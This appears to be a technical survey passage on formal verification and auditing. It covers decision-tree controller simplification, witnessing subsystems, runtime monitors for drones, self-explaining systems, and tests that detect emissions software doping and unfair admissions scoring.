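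The tool removes a state from the table before building the tree if the choice there cannot matter enough. This applies to four kinds of state:

- The controller never reaches the state.
- Every available action is equally good.
- Every choice leads to the same later state anyway.
- Even the worst behaviour from there on would lower the probability of success by no more than ε.

After building the tree, the tool tries replacing each test at the bottom with a single action. A model checker computes the success probability of every shortened tree. The tool keeps the best one and repeats until any further cut would exceed ε. The finished tree therefore comes with a guarantee, which earlier methods that simplified trees by simulation did not always provide.

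Kinská and colleagues compared dtControl 2+ε with other tools on 38 benchmarks, most of them with 40,000 to 500,000 states. It finished all but one within 20 minutes. Its best trees were always smaller than those of dtControl 2.0, and more than a hundred times smaller on 12 benchmarks. dtPaynt solved only 15 benchmarks and produced larger trees than dtControl 2+ε on nine of them. The strongest competitor was dtNESt, which repeatedly shrinks parts of a dtControl tree. The best dtControl 2+ε trees were never larger than dtNESt's, and were at most half the size on 23 benchmarks and less than a tenth of the size on 10.

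These "best" trees are the smallest from 12 settings. A fairer comparison uses a selection of three settings, which still beat dtNESt in most cases. The comparison also used dtNESt only with ε = 0, because dtNESt mostly failed with errors when allowed a loss.

With no permitted loss (ε = 0), 15 of the 38 trees had at most 15 nodes. The number rose to 28 with ε = 0.000001 and to 30 with ε = 0.01. The increase from 15 to 28 overstates the benefit of permitting a loss, since several runs with ε = 0 stopped because rounding errors had made the starting controller slightly worse than the best one.

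At ε = 0.01, a tree with a single node was enough for 18 benchmarks. Such a tree encodes the rule "take this action whenever it is available, and otherwise choose at random". One of these benchmarks is a protocol that keeps several processes from using a resource at the same time. For the goal that process 1 reaches a certain step, dtControl 2.0 needed 171,373 nodes, but the goal can be achieved with certainty from every reachable state, and one rule is enough to achieve it.

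In another protocol, processes pass tokens around until only one is left. This protocol succeeds with probability 1 whatever the controller does. dtControl 2.0 still produced a tree with 1,317 nodes, and dtControl 2+ε found nothing to put in a tree. Nearly half of these standard problems need almost no decisions, so the benchmarks contain fewer difficult controllers than their millions of table entries suggest.

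A fixed tolerance can be dangerous when the event to avoid is rare. Suppose the best controller keeps the probability of an accident at one in a million. With ε = 0.01, a tree could raise this probability to about one in a hundred and still pass the check. For a safety requirement, ε should be much smaller than the accident probability the engineer will accept.

A simplified tree is also a different controller from the one in the table. If the engineer installs the tree, it describes what the system will do, apart from the random choices. If she keeps the table and uses the tree only to explain it, the explanation may be wrong in the unusual situations investigators tend to ask about.

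### Small parts that account for a violation

When a system involves chance, a single trace usually cannot show that a probability is too high. A counterexample then needs many traces, and listing them all would not be useful. A witnessing subsystem is a part of the model that is enough on its own to prove that the probability is too high.

In the earlier example, a part degrades with probability 0.1, and then fails with probability 0.5 if degraded and 0.05 if sound. Suppose the specification requires a failure probability below 0.05. If we delete the sound state and count every run through it as harmless, the failure probability is still 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, which violates the specification. An engineer can therefore start with the degraded parts and ignore the rest. If the limit were 0.08, neither state would be enough by itself to violate it, and the smallest witness would be the whole model.

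Such a witness is valid because restoring the deleted states cannot lower the probability of failure. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves the corresponding theorem for several requirements together, provided that each sets a lower bound.

Funke, Jantsch and Baier (2019), in *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints*, found a way to get the witness and a proof of it together. The certificate assigns a number z(s) to every state s, which for each action must satisfy

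z(s) ≤ Σ P(s, t) × z(t),

where P(s, t) is the probability that the action leads from s to t. The target, here a failure, counts as 1, and a run that ends without it counts as 0. Each z(s) is then a lower bound on the probability of reaching the target from s. In the example, 0.5 for the degraded state, 0 for the sound state and 0.05 for the start satisfy all the inequalities. Anyone can check this by arithmetic. The states with positive numbers form the witness, so the smallest witness comes from the certificate with the most zeros.

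Finding it is NP-complete even if the model has no loops and no choices. Funke and colleagues therefore also use an approximate method. It first finds a certificate whose numbers have a small sum, then gives small numbers a high cost and solves the problem again, which pushes many of them to zero. Jantsch, Harder and colleagues (2020), in *SWITSS*, built a tool for both the exact and the approximate method and tested it on four protocols:

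| Protocol | States | Longest time, approximate method |
|---|---|---|
| randomised consensus | 786 | 3.5 s |
| anonymous web browsing | 27,849 | 191.6 s |
| file transfer | 31,749 | 366.1 s |
| shared data channel | 66,720 | 512.7 s |

The exact method hit its 20-minute limit on all four models, even the one with 786 states. It is therefore unknown how far the approximate witnesses are from the smallest ones, although Jantsch and colleagues found the approximate method close to the optimum on smaller models. *Witnessing Subsystems for Probabilistic Systems with Low Tree Width* (2021) describes another exact algorithm, which exploits a model's division into a chain of small blocks. It was tested on file-transfer models with 151 to 1,591 states, but the program returned only the size of the smallest witness, which can help to judge approximate methods but doesn't explain anything to an engineer.

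The minimum size of a witness depends on the claim. A small part of the model may be enough to show that some controller can reach the target with a given probability, even a high one. A witness showing that every controller does so has to cover all their choices. Funke and colleagues observed that this kind of witness grows towards the entire model as the threshold approaches the true probability. In such cases, even a minimal witness may not help the engineer work out where to look.

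### Size and readability

The size of a witness can also be measured in program commands or labels instead of states. *High-level Counterexamples for Probabilistic Automata* (2013) minimises the number of program commands needed to produce the error, which is closer to what a programmer can edit. The tool Brutus, from *Error Localization, Certificates, and Hints for Probabilistic Program Verification via Slicing* (2025), similarly cuts a program down to slices that exhibit an error. With SWITSS, a user can label the states, for example by component, and minimise the number of labels. In one small example, this replaces a witness with two labels by one that has an extra state but only one label, which an engineer who has to decide which team to call would prefer.

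Kinská and colleagues consider trees of up to 15 nodes explainable, but note that comprehensibility also depends on how complex the tests are. Some tests are unreadable even in a small tree. If a program encodes red, blue and green as 0, 1 and 2, it may produce the test "colour ≤ 1", or even one that adds half the colour to a speed. Ashok and colleagues avoid this by treating colours as categories. Their tool can also require a complicated test to be, say, twice as good as a simple one before choosing it.

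The problem recurs when a controller needs memory, as many temporal logic specifications require. The tree may then contain a test such as "automaton state ≤ 2". The state numbers are arbitrary and can change each time the tool runs, so the test has no fixed meaning for a reader to learn. Kinská and colleagues call the interpretability of such trees "somewhat questionable".

Even a meaningful test is readable only to some people. The 11-node cruise-control tree uses equations of motion, which suit an engineer but not most drivers. Notation matters too, since the 214-state automaton and the formula □◇r0 express the same cause. Node counts can rank two trees with similar tests, but not a tree against a formula or a subsystem. Baier, Chau and colleagues (2025) write in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* that small witnesses "might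 be easier to understand", which would have to be tested in experiments with readers.

A smaller explanation can also omit what the reader wanted to know. In one of the benchmarks for dtControl 2+ε, two stations share a data channel and should deliver their messages as fast as possible. With ε = 0.000001, the decision tree has five nodes and includes what to do when messages collide. With ε = 0.01, it has three nodes and no branch for collisions. The three-node tree scores better on size, but an engineer can't use it to find out how the controller handles a collision.

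## Case reports of systems that monitor and explain themselves

A cause, decision tree or witness computed from a formal model describes the model. If the running system behaves differently, an explanation can follow correctly from the model and still be false. Suppose a programmer changes the biased arbiter so that user 2 gets another chance once user 1 has been silent for an hour, but nobody updates the table. If user 2 still gets no grants because of a broken cable, a tool that works from the table will give user 1's request at step 0 as the cause.

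The model and the system can also differ from the start. A compiler may translate the model wrongly, a sensor may deliver false readings, or the designers may have made wrong assumptions about the system's surroundings. In *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS*, Adolf, Faymonville and colleagues (2018) describe a year's work on unmanned aircraft at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). They observe that such systems often fail in flight because unforeseen events invalidate the assumptions behind the requirements, not because of programming errors.

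Engineers can respond by checking the running system against the model. The DLR aircraft have a mission manager, which breaks a mission into manoeuvres and is essentially a large state machine. Adolf and colleagues wrote this state machine into a run-time monitor, which reports any transition the state machine does not allow. After such a report, engineers know they can't rely on explanations based on the state machine. A flight without reports is weaker evidence, because the monitor checked only the transitions that occurred on that flight.

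### A small monitor for a drone

Adolf and colleagues wrote their monitors in Lola, a language based on streams, which are sequences of values that grow as the system runs. Input streams contain sensor readings, output streams contain new values computed from other streams, and triggers raise an alarm when a condition is true. Lola's successor, RTLola, adds real-time features.

The following monitor, written in RTLola, raises an alarm when a drone leaves a rectangle of 500 by 300 metres. The inputs x and y are the drone's distances in metres east and north of the rectangle's south-west corner.

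```
input x: Float64
input y: Float64
output outside := x < 0.0 || x > 500.0 || y < 0.0 || y > 300.0
output was_outside := outside.offset(by: -1).defaults(to: false)
trigger outside && was_outside "Drone has left its permitted area"
```

The fourth line looks up the previous value of "outside" and uses "false" at the first step, which has no previous value. The alarm requires two readings in a row outside the rectangle, so a single faulty reading does not set it off:

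| Step | x | y | outside | was_outside | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 490 | 100 | false | false | no |
| 1 | 501 | 100 | true | false | no |
| 2 | 498 | 100 | false | true | no |
| 3 | 503 | 100 | true | false | no |
| 4 | 507 | 100 | true | true | yes |

The monitor needs to store only the current values and one earlier truth value, however long the drone flies. A compiler can work out from the specification how far back each stream refers and reserve the memory before take-off. Even an average over the last minute, updated once a second, needs only a sum and a count for each of the last 60 seconds. If the monitor may have to wait indefinitely for a future reading, there is no such limit on the memory it needs.

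Real permitted areas are usually polygons. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2020) describes a monitor that checks whether a drone has crossed the boundary of such an area. For each edge of the polygon, the monitor computes where the line through the drone's last two positions meets the line through the edge. It raises an alarm if that point lies both on the edge and between the two positions. This also catches a drone that cuts across an inward corner between two readings.

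The longer calculation leaves more room for mistakes. In the paper's listing for a single edge, the slope of the drone's path is its change in longitude divided by its change in latitude. If the latitude hardly changes, the listing skips this division and the trigger cannot fire. Even a monitor that ran the printed listing perfectly could therefore miss a drone that crossed the edge flying due east. The complete specification may handle this case separately.

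### From replayed logs to a test flight

Adolf and colleagues first ran their monitors on recorded flights and then on a flight computer connected to a simulated world. The monitors shared this computer with the flight control software and could have slowed that software down. The control components still ran 50 times a second. Their timing changed only when the monitors processed 100 steps in one burst, and the change was slight.

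For the DLR's unmanned helicopter superARTIS, Baumeister and colleagues moved the monitor to a separate chip, an FPGA, whose circuits engineers can configure. They wrote three specifications covering the permitted area, the plausibility of sensor readings and agreement between sensors. Each needed less than 600 bytes of memory and at most about 2.1 watts.

They tested these monitors by replaying sensor data from earlier missions at the original speed. On one mission, the helicopter had crossed the boundary of its permitted area twelve times, and the monitor detected every crossing. In another recording, someone had pushed an aircraft across an enclosed yard, where the walls reflected the satellite signals. The monitor raised 113 alarms about the GPS receiver and another 36 because the receiver disagreed with the motion sensors. Many of the 113 had the same cause, such as too few satellites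 in range, so an operator would have had to work out which alarms belonged together.

The 2020 paper announced a test flight of superARTIS. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a flight in a later project with DLR researchers and the aircraft manufacturer Volocopter. This flight used the VoloDrone, a cargo drone that can carry up to 200 kilograms, and the monitor sent reports to the remote pilot's ground station.

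Before a flight, a monitor had to pass tests on log files, in simulation and on the aircraft's hardware. Each stage delivered its data in a different format, so the team put a conversion layer around the monitor and left the specification unchanged, which kept the earlier test results valid. One monitor that did not get as far as a flight checked an outside supplier's remote-control system, which had to switch to its secondary controller within 200 milliseconds of losing the main one. A manufacturer can submit the results of such checks to the aviation authority.

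The test flight shows that a monitor generated from a formal specification can work with a real aircraft and inform its pilot. The paper does not establish that the monitor benefited the pilot or the aircraft, because it does not count correct and false alarms, and one flight without a comparison could not show whether the pilot made better decisions. Adolf and colleagues call monitoring "highly beneficial" for system design and development, but they base this on their experience as developers rather than on a measured comparison of teams with and without monitors.

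Sensor noise is a further difficulty. If the drone's position is measured only to within 3 metres, the drone may already be outside the rectangle when the reading is 498. *Predictive Zonotope Reduction* (Krsmanović, Kohn and colleagues, 2026) uses RLola, an extension of RTLola that computes with the set of all values the true state might have. RLola raises an alarm if any of these values violates the specification. It therefore misses no violation as long as the sensor errors stay within the assumed limits, but it also raises false alarms.

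These sets become more complicated with every reading, so the monitor has to replace them with simpler, larger ones, which causes more false alarms. Krsmanović and colleagues let the monitor choose a method of simplification at each step instead of always using the same one. This significantly reduced the false alarm rate on a simulated robot arm.

### Proving that a monitor matches its specification

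A monitor is useful for checking a system only if its own code is correct. In *Verified Rust Monitors for Lola Specifications*, Finkbeiner, Oswald and colleagues (2020) present a compiler that translates Lola specifications into Rust and adds annotations from which the Viper toolkit can prove the Rust code correct.

The compiled monitor stores only a few recent values and overwrites the older ones. For the proof, the compiler adds a "ghost memory", an imaginary record of every value since the start. Viper proves that after each step the monitor's real memory matches the latest entries in this record, and that each new value is the one the specification requires. By induction, the monitor is correct for inputs of any length.

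The proof took a median of 225 seconds for a monitor of a drone's altitude and about 15 minutes for a monitor of network traffic. It failed for a third specification, taken from the DLR study by Adolf and colleagues, because the monitor might divide by zero. For example, the specification divides by the time since the last message, which is zero if two messages have the same timestamp. Finkbeiner and colleagues rewrote the specification without division, but only four runs of the proof succeeded. Two did not finish within three hours, and four crashed or ended without a clear result.

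This compiler handles Lola but not RTLola, the language of the VoloDrone monitors. According to Perspicuous Computing's *Programming Abstractions for Cyber-Physical Systems*, one aim of a project at the centre is to develop a verifying compiler for monitoring, partly so that investigators can trust the recorded data.

NASA researchers write monitors in a similar language, Copilot, whose compiler produces C code. In *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, Scott, Perez and colleagues (2026) present a tool that checks each compiled monitor instead of proving the whole compiler correct. It proves that the states of the specification and the C program match at the start and still match after every step, so both raise the same alarms at the same steps. While developing the tool, the team found several bugs in Copilot. In one, the compiled code gave the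 sign of 0 as 1, although the specification language defines it as 0.

NASA's Langley Research Center flew drones with monitors checked in this way. The monitors warned of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. The case for flying them included the proof of correct compilation and tests of their memory use and running time.

Such a proof still depends on other software. The tool examines the program after another compiler, Clang, translates it with optimisation off. Engineers who switch optimisation on for the flight must trust Clang to preserve the program's behaviour. For calculations with decimal numbers, the tool by default checks only that both versions apply the same operations in the same order. It also cannot check whether the specification expresses what the engineers wanted, so it would not detect that a fence monitor misses drones flying due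 east.

### The MAB-EX loop

Operators can usually learn from an alarm that something is wrong, but not why. *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems* (Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues, 2019) proposes a loop called MAB-EX (monitor, analyse, build, explain) that engineers can add to an existing system. In the paper's example, a roadside controller decides which cars may enter the narrow section at some roadworks. One car has to stop, which puzzles its driver because the works are on the opposite lane and the road ahead looks free.

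1. Monitor: the system records the car's lane and the controller's answer, which is that the car may not enter.
2. Analyse: it decides whether anyone needs an explanation. Here a refusal is enough, but a question from the driver or unusual behaviour could also start the process.
3. Build: it searches an explanation model for the reasons. One rule refuses entry while a car is coming through from the other side, and another refuses entry if a priority vehicle has registered. Both conditions are true.
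4. Explain: it turns this result into a sentence for the driver, who learns that other cars are passing in the opposite direction and that a priority vehicle has registered.

If the driver asks why there is a priority vehicle, the system goes back through the earlier states to when an emergency vehicle registered. Either vehicle would have been enough for the refusal, but the driver needs to hear about both because she must wait for both.

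Engineers can write the explanation model by hand, as a tree that connects each action to its possible reasons. Such a tree is easy to add to an existing system, but it covers only the events its author foresaw, and nothing guarantees that it agrees with the code. The rules in the example are executable, and Blumreiter and colleagues point out that they could also serve as the controller's final program, leaving no separate model to keep consistent with the code. But the system assembles its sentences from hand-written comments in the rules. If a programmer changes a rule's condition and forgets to update the comment, the driver will get a false reason.

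The roadworks example is a sketch on paper and involved no drivers. *From Specification Models to Explanation Models* (2022) describes how to extract explanation models from timed automata (state machines with clocks). In *From Explanation Correctness to Explanation Goodness*, Schwammberger calls this framework "only conceptual" so far, apart from example applications to a self-driving controller and to digital twins (software replicas of machines).

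### Explanations from provably correct models

Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, derive nine requirements for self-explaining systems from earlier definitions and lists. For example, a system must be able to produce explanations, and people must be able to understand their form and content. The fifth and most demanding requirement is that an explanation must be deducible from provably correct models of the system and its context. The sixth is that it must measurably help its audience. Their definition includes both requirements, so information counts as an explanation only if it is provably correct and measurably contributes to understanding.

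Engineers usually prove only that a model meets its specification, and the arbiter's outdated table would pass that test. To rule out such cases, the fifth requirement would also have to include evidence that the code matches the model, such as the proofs for Copilot monitors. Leue and colleagues argue that explanations of systems can be completely correct because systems correspond to models from the ground up, but they concede that models of the context are always idealised.

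This also excludes too much as a definition. A mechanic who tells a driver the true reason for a breakdown has explained it, even if he has proved nothing. Schwammberger's earlier paper treats correctness and goodness as separate qualities that an explanation may have, which seems better and suits an audit that reports on each.

Leue and colleagues apply their requirements to a traffic-management system at a city junction, in two short scenarios. In the first, Alice is on her way to work in a self-driving car. The system tells her about roadworks on her usual route, and the car takes a faster one. In the second, Bob is driving an emergency vehicle towards a junction he cannot see clearly, and asks for the fastest safe way through. The system sends a route to his navigation device, along with live pictures of the junction so that he can check it.

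They conclude that the scenarios confirm all their requirements, but they wrote the scenarios themselves and did not build the system. The case is more useful for the contrast between Alice and Bob. If the roadworks ended yesterday and the system's map is out of date, Alice gets an explanation that follows from the system's model but is false, and she cannot tell. Bob can compare the route with the pictures, which do not depend on the map, if he has time to look at them.

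### Software changes and accident logs

MAB-EX includes a component for updating the explanation model. If the system does something the model does not contain, such as an emergency manoeuvre in extreme weather, it cannot explain that behaviour immediately, but it can learn the behaviour from data or by asking experts and explain it the next time. A model learned from observations is not provably correct, however, so these explanations would violate Leue and colleagues' fifth requirement until somebody had verified the new model. The survey *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) mentions a version of MAB-EX in which a digital twin provides the explanations. A twin can receive current data from the machine, but somebody still has to change the twin's rules when the machine's software changes.

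Blumreiter and colleagues do not assign responsibility for updates, but they note that hand-written trees require knowledge that only the people who build or maintain the system have. This responsibility should therefore probably fall on whoever releases the new software. The easiest approach is to make the check part of every release. NASA's tool runs alongside the Copilot compiler, so engineers can get a new proof for every new version of a monitor. The Volocopter monitors check at start-up that the aircraft supplies every input named in the specification. This catches a missing input, but would not catch an altitude that now arrives in feet instead of metres.

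Schloss Dagstuhl's *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems* notes that after an accident, lawyers and insurers also need to find out what caused the failure and who is responsible. A list of alarms is not enough for this, even if it satisfies a legal duty to log events. Investigators cannot rely on the monitor's memory either, because the monitor overwrites old values to stay within its memory limit. The DLR aircraft have a separate logger that stores sensor data and the output of all modules, so engineers can define a new property after a flight and check it against the recorded data.

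An investigator needs a timestamped record of inputs, commands and changes of state, and the versions of the software, specification and explanation model that were in use. Without the versions, she may explain an accident using a model that was changed afterwards. To find out whether the aircraft would have stayed clear of a house if it had turned back at the first alarm, she also needs a simulation of the aircraft, which she should first test against the recorded flight.

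## Audits that detect hidden behaviour in deployed products

A manufacturer that profits from hidden behaviour wants to keep it hidden, unlike the engineers who put monitors on drones to learn how the aircraft behaved. Auditors therefore cannot rely on the manufacturer for a truthful formal model or log, and can only feed the product inputs and measure its outputs.

Diesel cars are the best-known case. For more than ten years, manufacturers equipped millions of them with software that cleaned the exhaust properly during official tests but much less on the road. The practice became public in autumn 2015.

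At that time, the European Union tested emissions with a single speed profile, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), which repeated one urban pattern four times and ended with a faster stretch. A driver followed the profile for 1,180 seconds on a chassis dynamometer, whose rollers let the wheels turn while the car stayed in place. Before the test, the driver completed the faster stretch three times, then left the car to cool for 6 to 36 hours at 20 to 30 °C. Biewer, Dimitrova and colleagues (2020), in *Conformance Relations and Hyperproperties for Doping Detection in Time and Space*, note that these peculiarities of the test were easy to identify, which made cheating easy. Hardly anyone reproduces them on a road, so a program could use them to recognise the test and clean the exhaust fully only then.

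### Software doping

*Facets of Software Doping* (Barthe, D'Argenio and colleagues, 2016) calls a system doped if its manufacturer has included hidden functionality that intentionally favours some party against the interest of society or of the software's licensee. Some printers refuse technically compatible cartridges from other makers, or warn of low toner too early so that customers buy more. Some laptops won't charge from another company's charger. One phone reportedly ran faster whenever its software detected a benchmark test. The software in the diesel emissions scandal also changed its behaviour when it detected a test, but with more at stake.

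Intention is hard to establish from outside. In 2016, an update disabled iPhones that unauthorised shops had repaired. The cause turned out to be a glitch, which Apple fixed, but the update had looked like a punishment for using those shops. The same behaviour would have been software doping if Apple had intended it. Barthe and colleagues therefore leave intention out of their more precise definitions. An audit based on these definitions can show that a product behaves suspiciously, but not that anyone intended it to.

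A manufacturer can find its own bugs before it sells a product, but Biewer, D'Argenio and Hermanns (2019) point out in *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* that somebody else has to uncover doping, after production and usually without the manufacturer's help.

### When a program counts as clean

D'Argenio, Barthe and colleagues (2017), in *Is your software on dope?*, turned the idea into formal definitions. Under the simplest definition, a printer is clean if a standard document prints the same with every compatible cartridge. The definition doesn't restrict how the printer handles non-standard documents, so a maker may offer a new file format that needs a special cartridge. But a doped diesel car also counts as clean, because the official test is the only standard input and the car behaves well on it.

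Robust cleanness extends the demand to inputs near the standard ones. It depends on a contract, which specifies:

- the standard inputs, such as the official drive
- a distance d_in between inputs, such as the difference in speed
- a distance d_out between outputs, such as the difference in emitted nitrogen oxides (NOx) per kilometre
- an input threshold κᵢ and an output threshold κₒ

If a program P always gives the same output for the same input, it is robustly clean when, for every standard input i and every other input i′,

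d_in(i, i′) ≤ κᵢ implies d_out(P(i), P(i′)) ≤ κₒ.

Suppose the thresholds are 15 km/h and 40 mg/km. The NOx figures in this table are invented:

| Drive | Largest difference in speed from the official drive | NOx | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| official | 0 km/h | 60 mg/km | sets the standard |
| A | 8 km/h | 85 mg/km | keeps the contract |
| B | 12 km/h | 150 mg/km | breaks the contract |
| C | 30 km/h | 300 mg/km | outside the contract |

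Drive B breaks the contract because it is close to the official drive but emits 90 mg/km more. Drive C emits even more, but the contract does not apply to drives that far from the official one. A drive close to the official one that emitted only 10 mg/km would also break the contract, because the contract limits how much emissions can differ, whether they are higher or lower. An auditor therefore has to check whether emissions rose or fell before accusing anyone.

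The generalised version replaces the two thresholds with a function f, so that the permitted difference in output depends on the difference in input:

d_out(P(i), P(i′)) ≤ f(d_in(i, i′)).

With f(d) = 10 + 3d, drive A is allowed to differ from the official result by up to 34 mg/km, B by up to 46 and C by up to 100. A still passes, but now both B and C fail. The function can also be infinite where the contract should set no limit. If f is κₒ up to a distance of κᵢ and infinite beyond, the contract is equivalent to the version with two thresholds.

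A car can emit different amounts on identical drives because its exhaust-cleaning system sometimes regenerates. The full definitions therefore compare sets of possible outputs. Every output the car could produce on the official drive must have a close counterpart on the nearby drive, and vice versa. Robust cleanness also applies second by second, and no longer restricts the output once the speed has differed from the official drive by more than the threshold.

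### Tests on real cars

In the 2019 study, Biewer and colleagues put a Nissan NV200 Evalia with a Renault diesel engine on a dynamometer and measured the exhaust with a portable instrument. They set the thresholds at 15 km/h and 180 mg/km. Besides the NEDC, they report two variations. One accelerates harder at four points, at 1.5 instead of 0.94 m/s². The other adds a wave to the speed, so that the car is alternately up to 5 km/h faster and slower than the NEDC prescribes. The table also includes two later drives on public roads:

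| Car | Drive | NOx measured | Upper limit applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan NV200 | NEDC | 180 mg/km | none (sets the standard) |
| Nissan NV200 | harder acceleration | 204 mg/km | 360 mg/km (contract) |
| Nissan NV200 | added wave | 584 mg/km | 360 mg/km (contract) |
| Audi A6 | first road drive | 214 mg/km | 168 mg/km (law) |
| Audi A6 | second road drive | 99 mg/km | 168 mg/km (law), but not a valid test |

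The wave more than tripled the Nissan's emissions, although the car's speed always differed from the NEDC drive by less than 14 km/h. The car emitted slightly less carbon dioxide than on the NEDC, which suggests that the engine did not burn more fuel.

This is good evidence that the test result is a poor guide to similar drives, but weaker evidence of deliberate cheating. The wave makes the car speed up and slow down constantly, and the contract measures how close two drives are by speed alone. An engine driven this way might produce more NOx without any hidden switch. The study also gives only one result for each drive, and the NEDC result did not match the car's data sheet. Biewer and colleagues think the mismatch was probably because they lacked the manufacturer's calibration and optimisations.

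A human driver's timing errors are another difficulty. Where the profile gains 3.4 km/h every second, a driver who is five seconds late is 17 km/h too slow. The contract then sets no limit on emissions for the rest of the drive. For tests with the same model in November 2020, Biewer and colleagues used a definition that also tolerates small shifts in time. Two drives count as close if every moment of one has a moment in the other that is at most τ seconds away and has a similar speed. Without a limit on τ, an auditor can even rearrange parts of the cycle. They also designed a test that runs the whole cycle twice, the second time with a hot engine. They report that the new definition exposed a case of doping that robust cleanness missed.

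Few people can afford such tests, since a portable instrument costs about €250,000. *RTLola on Board* (Biewer, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2021) presents LolaDrives, an Android app that reads the car's own sensors through a Bluetooth adapter costing about €10. A stream monitor in the app checks whether a drive satisfies the EU's rules for emissions tests on public roads. The drive must last 90 to 120 minutes, include set proportions of urban, rural and motorway driving by distance, and be neither too aggressive nor too gentle. The app shows the driver which conditions the drive has yet to meet.

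The two road drives in the table come from this work, which used an Audi A6 Avant hybrid diesel. The first drive was a valid test, and the car exceeded the legal limit. The second was slightly too aggressive to be valid, yet the car emitted less than half as much NOx per kilometre, so a single drive is a poor basis for judging a car. Biewer and colleagues treat the app's results only as indications, because the sensors are uncalibrated and the precision of the manufacturer's data is unknown. A manufacturer willing to cheat on emissions could also falsify these data. The app is therefore better suited to choosing cars for a proper test than to proving a violation.

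### Searching for the most revealing drive

The wave in the Nissan test was a person's idea. Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) let a program look for the drive most likely to break the contract, a technique called falsification. It gives every drive a margin, which is κₒ minus the difference in NOx from the official drive. In the invented example, drive A has a margin of 15 and drive B of −50. A negative margin means that the drive breaks the contract. The search works as follows:

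1. Start with a drive inside the input threshold.
2. Change it at random, staying inside the threshold, and compute the new margin.
3. If the margin has shrunk, continue from the changed drive. If it has grown, do so only with probability exp(−β × growth).
4. Stop when the margin is negative or after 3,000 attempts, and return the drive with the smallest margin.

The search sometimes accepts a larger margin because it could otherwise get stuck at a drive that is worse than all its small variations but not the worst overall. The number β controls how often this happens. If β is 0.1, the search accepts an increase of 10 in the margin with probability 0.37.

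Nobody can drive a car through thousands of cycles, so the program predicts emissions from recorded road drives. For each second of a proposed drive, it averages the NOx from all recorded moments with a similar speed and acceleration. Biewer and colleagues did this for an Audi A6 registered in June 2020 and for its successor from 2021. They allowed NOx to exceed the NEDC value by 88 mg/km for the older car and 40 mg/km for the newer one, which is the difference between the legal limits on the road and in the laboratory.

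For the older car, the program predicted 86 mg/km on the NEDC and found a drive with a predicted 182 mg/km. The contract allows 88 mg/km more than the NEDC figure, so this drive was 8 mg/km over the limit. (The paper gives the limit as 172 mg/km, but 86 + 88 is 174.) For the newer car, the program predicted 9 mg/km on the NEDC, and the highest prediction it found in 100 searches was 11 mg/km.

All these figures are predictions, and the team has left test drives of the cycles it found to future work. The predictions are uncertain for two reasons. First, the method treats accelerations within 2 m/s² of each other as similar. This margin is larger than the hardest acceleration the Nissan test prescribed, so the average can mix moments of speeding up with moments of braking. Second, the predictor considers each moment separately and uses data only from road drives, so it cannot represent software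 that recognises the official test by its sequence of speeds, which is the kind of cheating that started the affair.

Biewer and colleagues propose a loop for handling wrong predictions. A tester drives the suspicious cycle with the real car, and if the car satisfies the contract, the new measurements improve the predictor and the search starts again. Used this way, falsification saves laboratory time by suggesting which cycles to test, and the measurements determine whether the car violates the contract.

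### A monitor for admissions scores

The same definition can also help a person who oversees decisions about people. Biewer and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical university where software scores PhD applicants using the ranking of their last university, their grade average and a test result. An employee must reject everyone below a cut-off unless she finds a fault in the scoring, but she cannot check thousands of cases by hand.

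No applicant is "standard" in the way the NEDC was. The monitor therefore takes each real applicant as the standard and searches for an invented applicant whose score differs too much, given how similar the two are. It computes

f(distance between the applicants) − (difference between their scores)

and uses falsification to make this number as small as possible. A negative result means that the program treats two similar applicants too differently. If the monitor compared only real applicants, it could detect unfair treatment of one person only if a suitable second person happened to apply.

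An older definition of individual fairness, by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, allows scores to differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between two people. Biewer and colleagues use a made-up scoring of job applicants to show why this is too crude. Two applicants at a distance of 0.0045 differ in score by 0.03 because only one just reaches a required minimum skill mark. Biewer and colleagues consider this difference fair, and allowing it requires a multiple of at least 6.7. But at a distance of 0.031, the same multiple allows a difference of 0.21, so a jump of 0.18 that they consider unfair goes undetected. A function f can instead allow roughly eight times the distance for tiny differences between people and four times for somewhat larger ones. The limits are then 0.037 in the fair case and 0.126 in the unfair one, so only the unfair jump sets off the monitor.

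In the admissions story, the monitor flags three of 4,096 applicants. Alexa's score is below the cut-off. Her invented counterpart, who differs only in being from the university ranked just below hers, gets a much higher score. The employee finds out that most students at Alexa's university are people of colour, unlike those at the other university, and suspects discrimination. John's counterpart scores much lower than he does. The employee sees in John's file that he got only 13% in the test, and rejects him. Eugene's score seems too high, but he would have passed the cut-off anyway.

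The story shows how an alarm could direct an overseer's attention, and that it may count for or against an applicant. The program and the applicants are invented, so the story provides no evidence that real overseers would decide better. An alarm proves that the program broke the chosen contract, but the employee still has to judge whether there was a good reason for the difference. If there is no alarm, the search may have missed a counterpart.

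Even a perfect search cannot detect some unfairness. If the official ranking undervalues certain universities, the program passes on unfairness already present in its input. A program may also lower a whole group's scores so gradually that the scores of similar applicants never differ by more than f allows.

### Who sets the contract

Biewer and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could publish thresholds for their cars as a selling point, or that authorities could set them by law. If a manufacturer offers no contract, an auditor can choose very generous thresholds so that any violation is still convincing. The Nissan's violation meets this standard. The car emitted 404 mg/km more with the wave than without, so it would have broken the contract even if the threshold had been more than twice as high. For the older Audi, the predicted excess is 96 mg/km and the threshold was 88, so a threshold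 of 100 would have reversed the verdict. Auditors should therefore report the threshold at which their verdict changes.

The choice of distances matters at least as much. In the Nissan contract, two drives with the same speeds have distance 0, even if one is in summer and the other in frost. The contract would therefore flag software that reduces exhaust cleaning in cold weather to save money, but it would also flag a car whose exhaust cleaning works less well in the cold for physical reasons. With applicants, a large part of deciding what is fair is deciding how similar two people from different universities are. Biewer and colleagues acknowledge that there are no default choices and leave the question for several disciplines to answer together.

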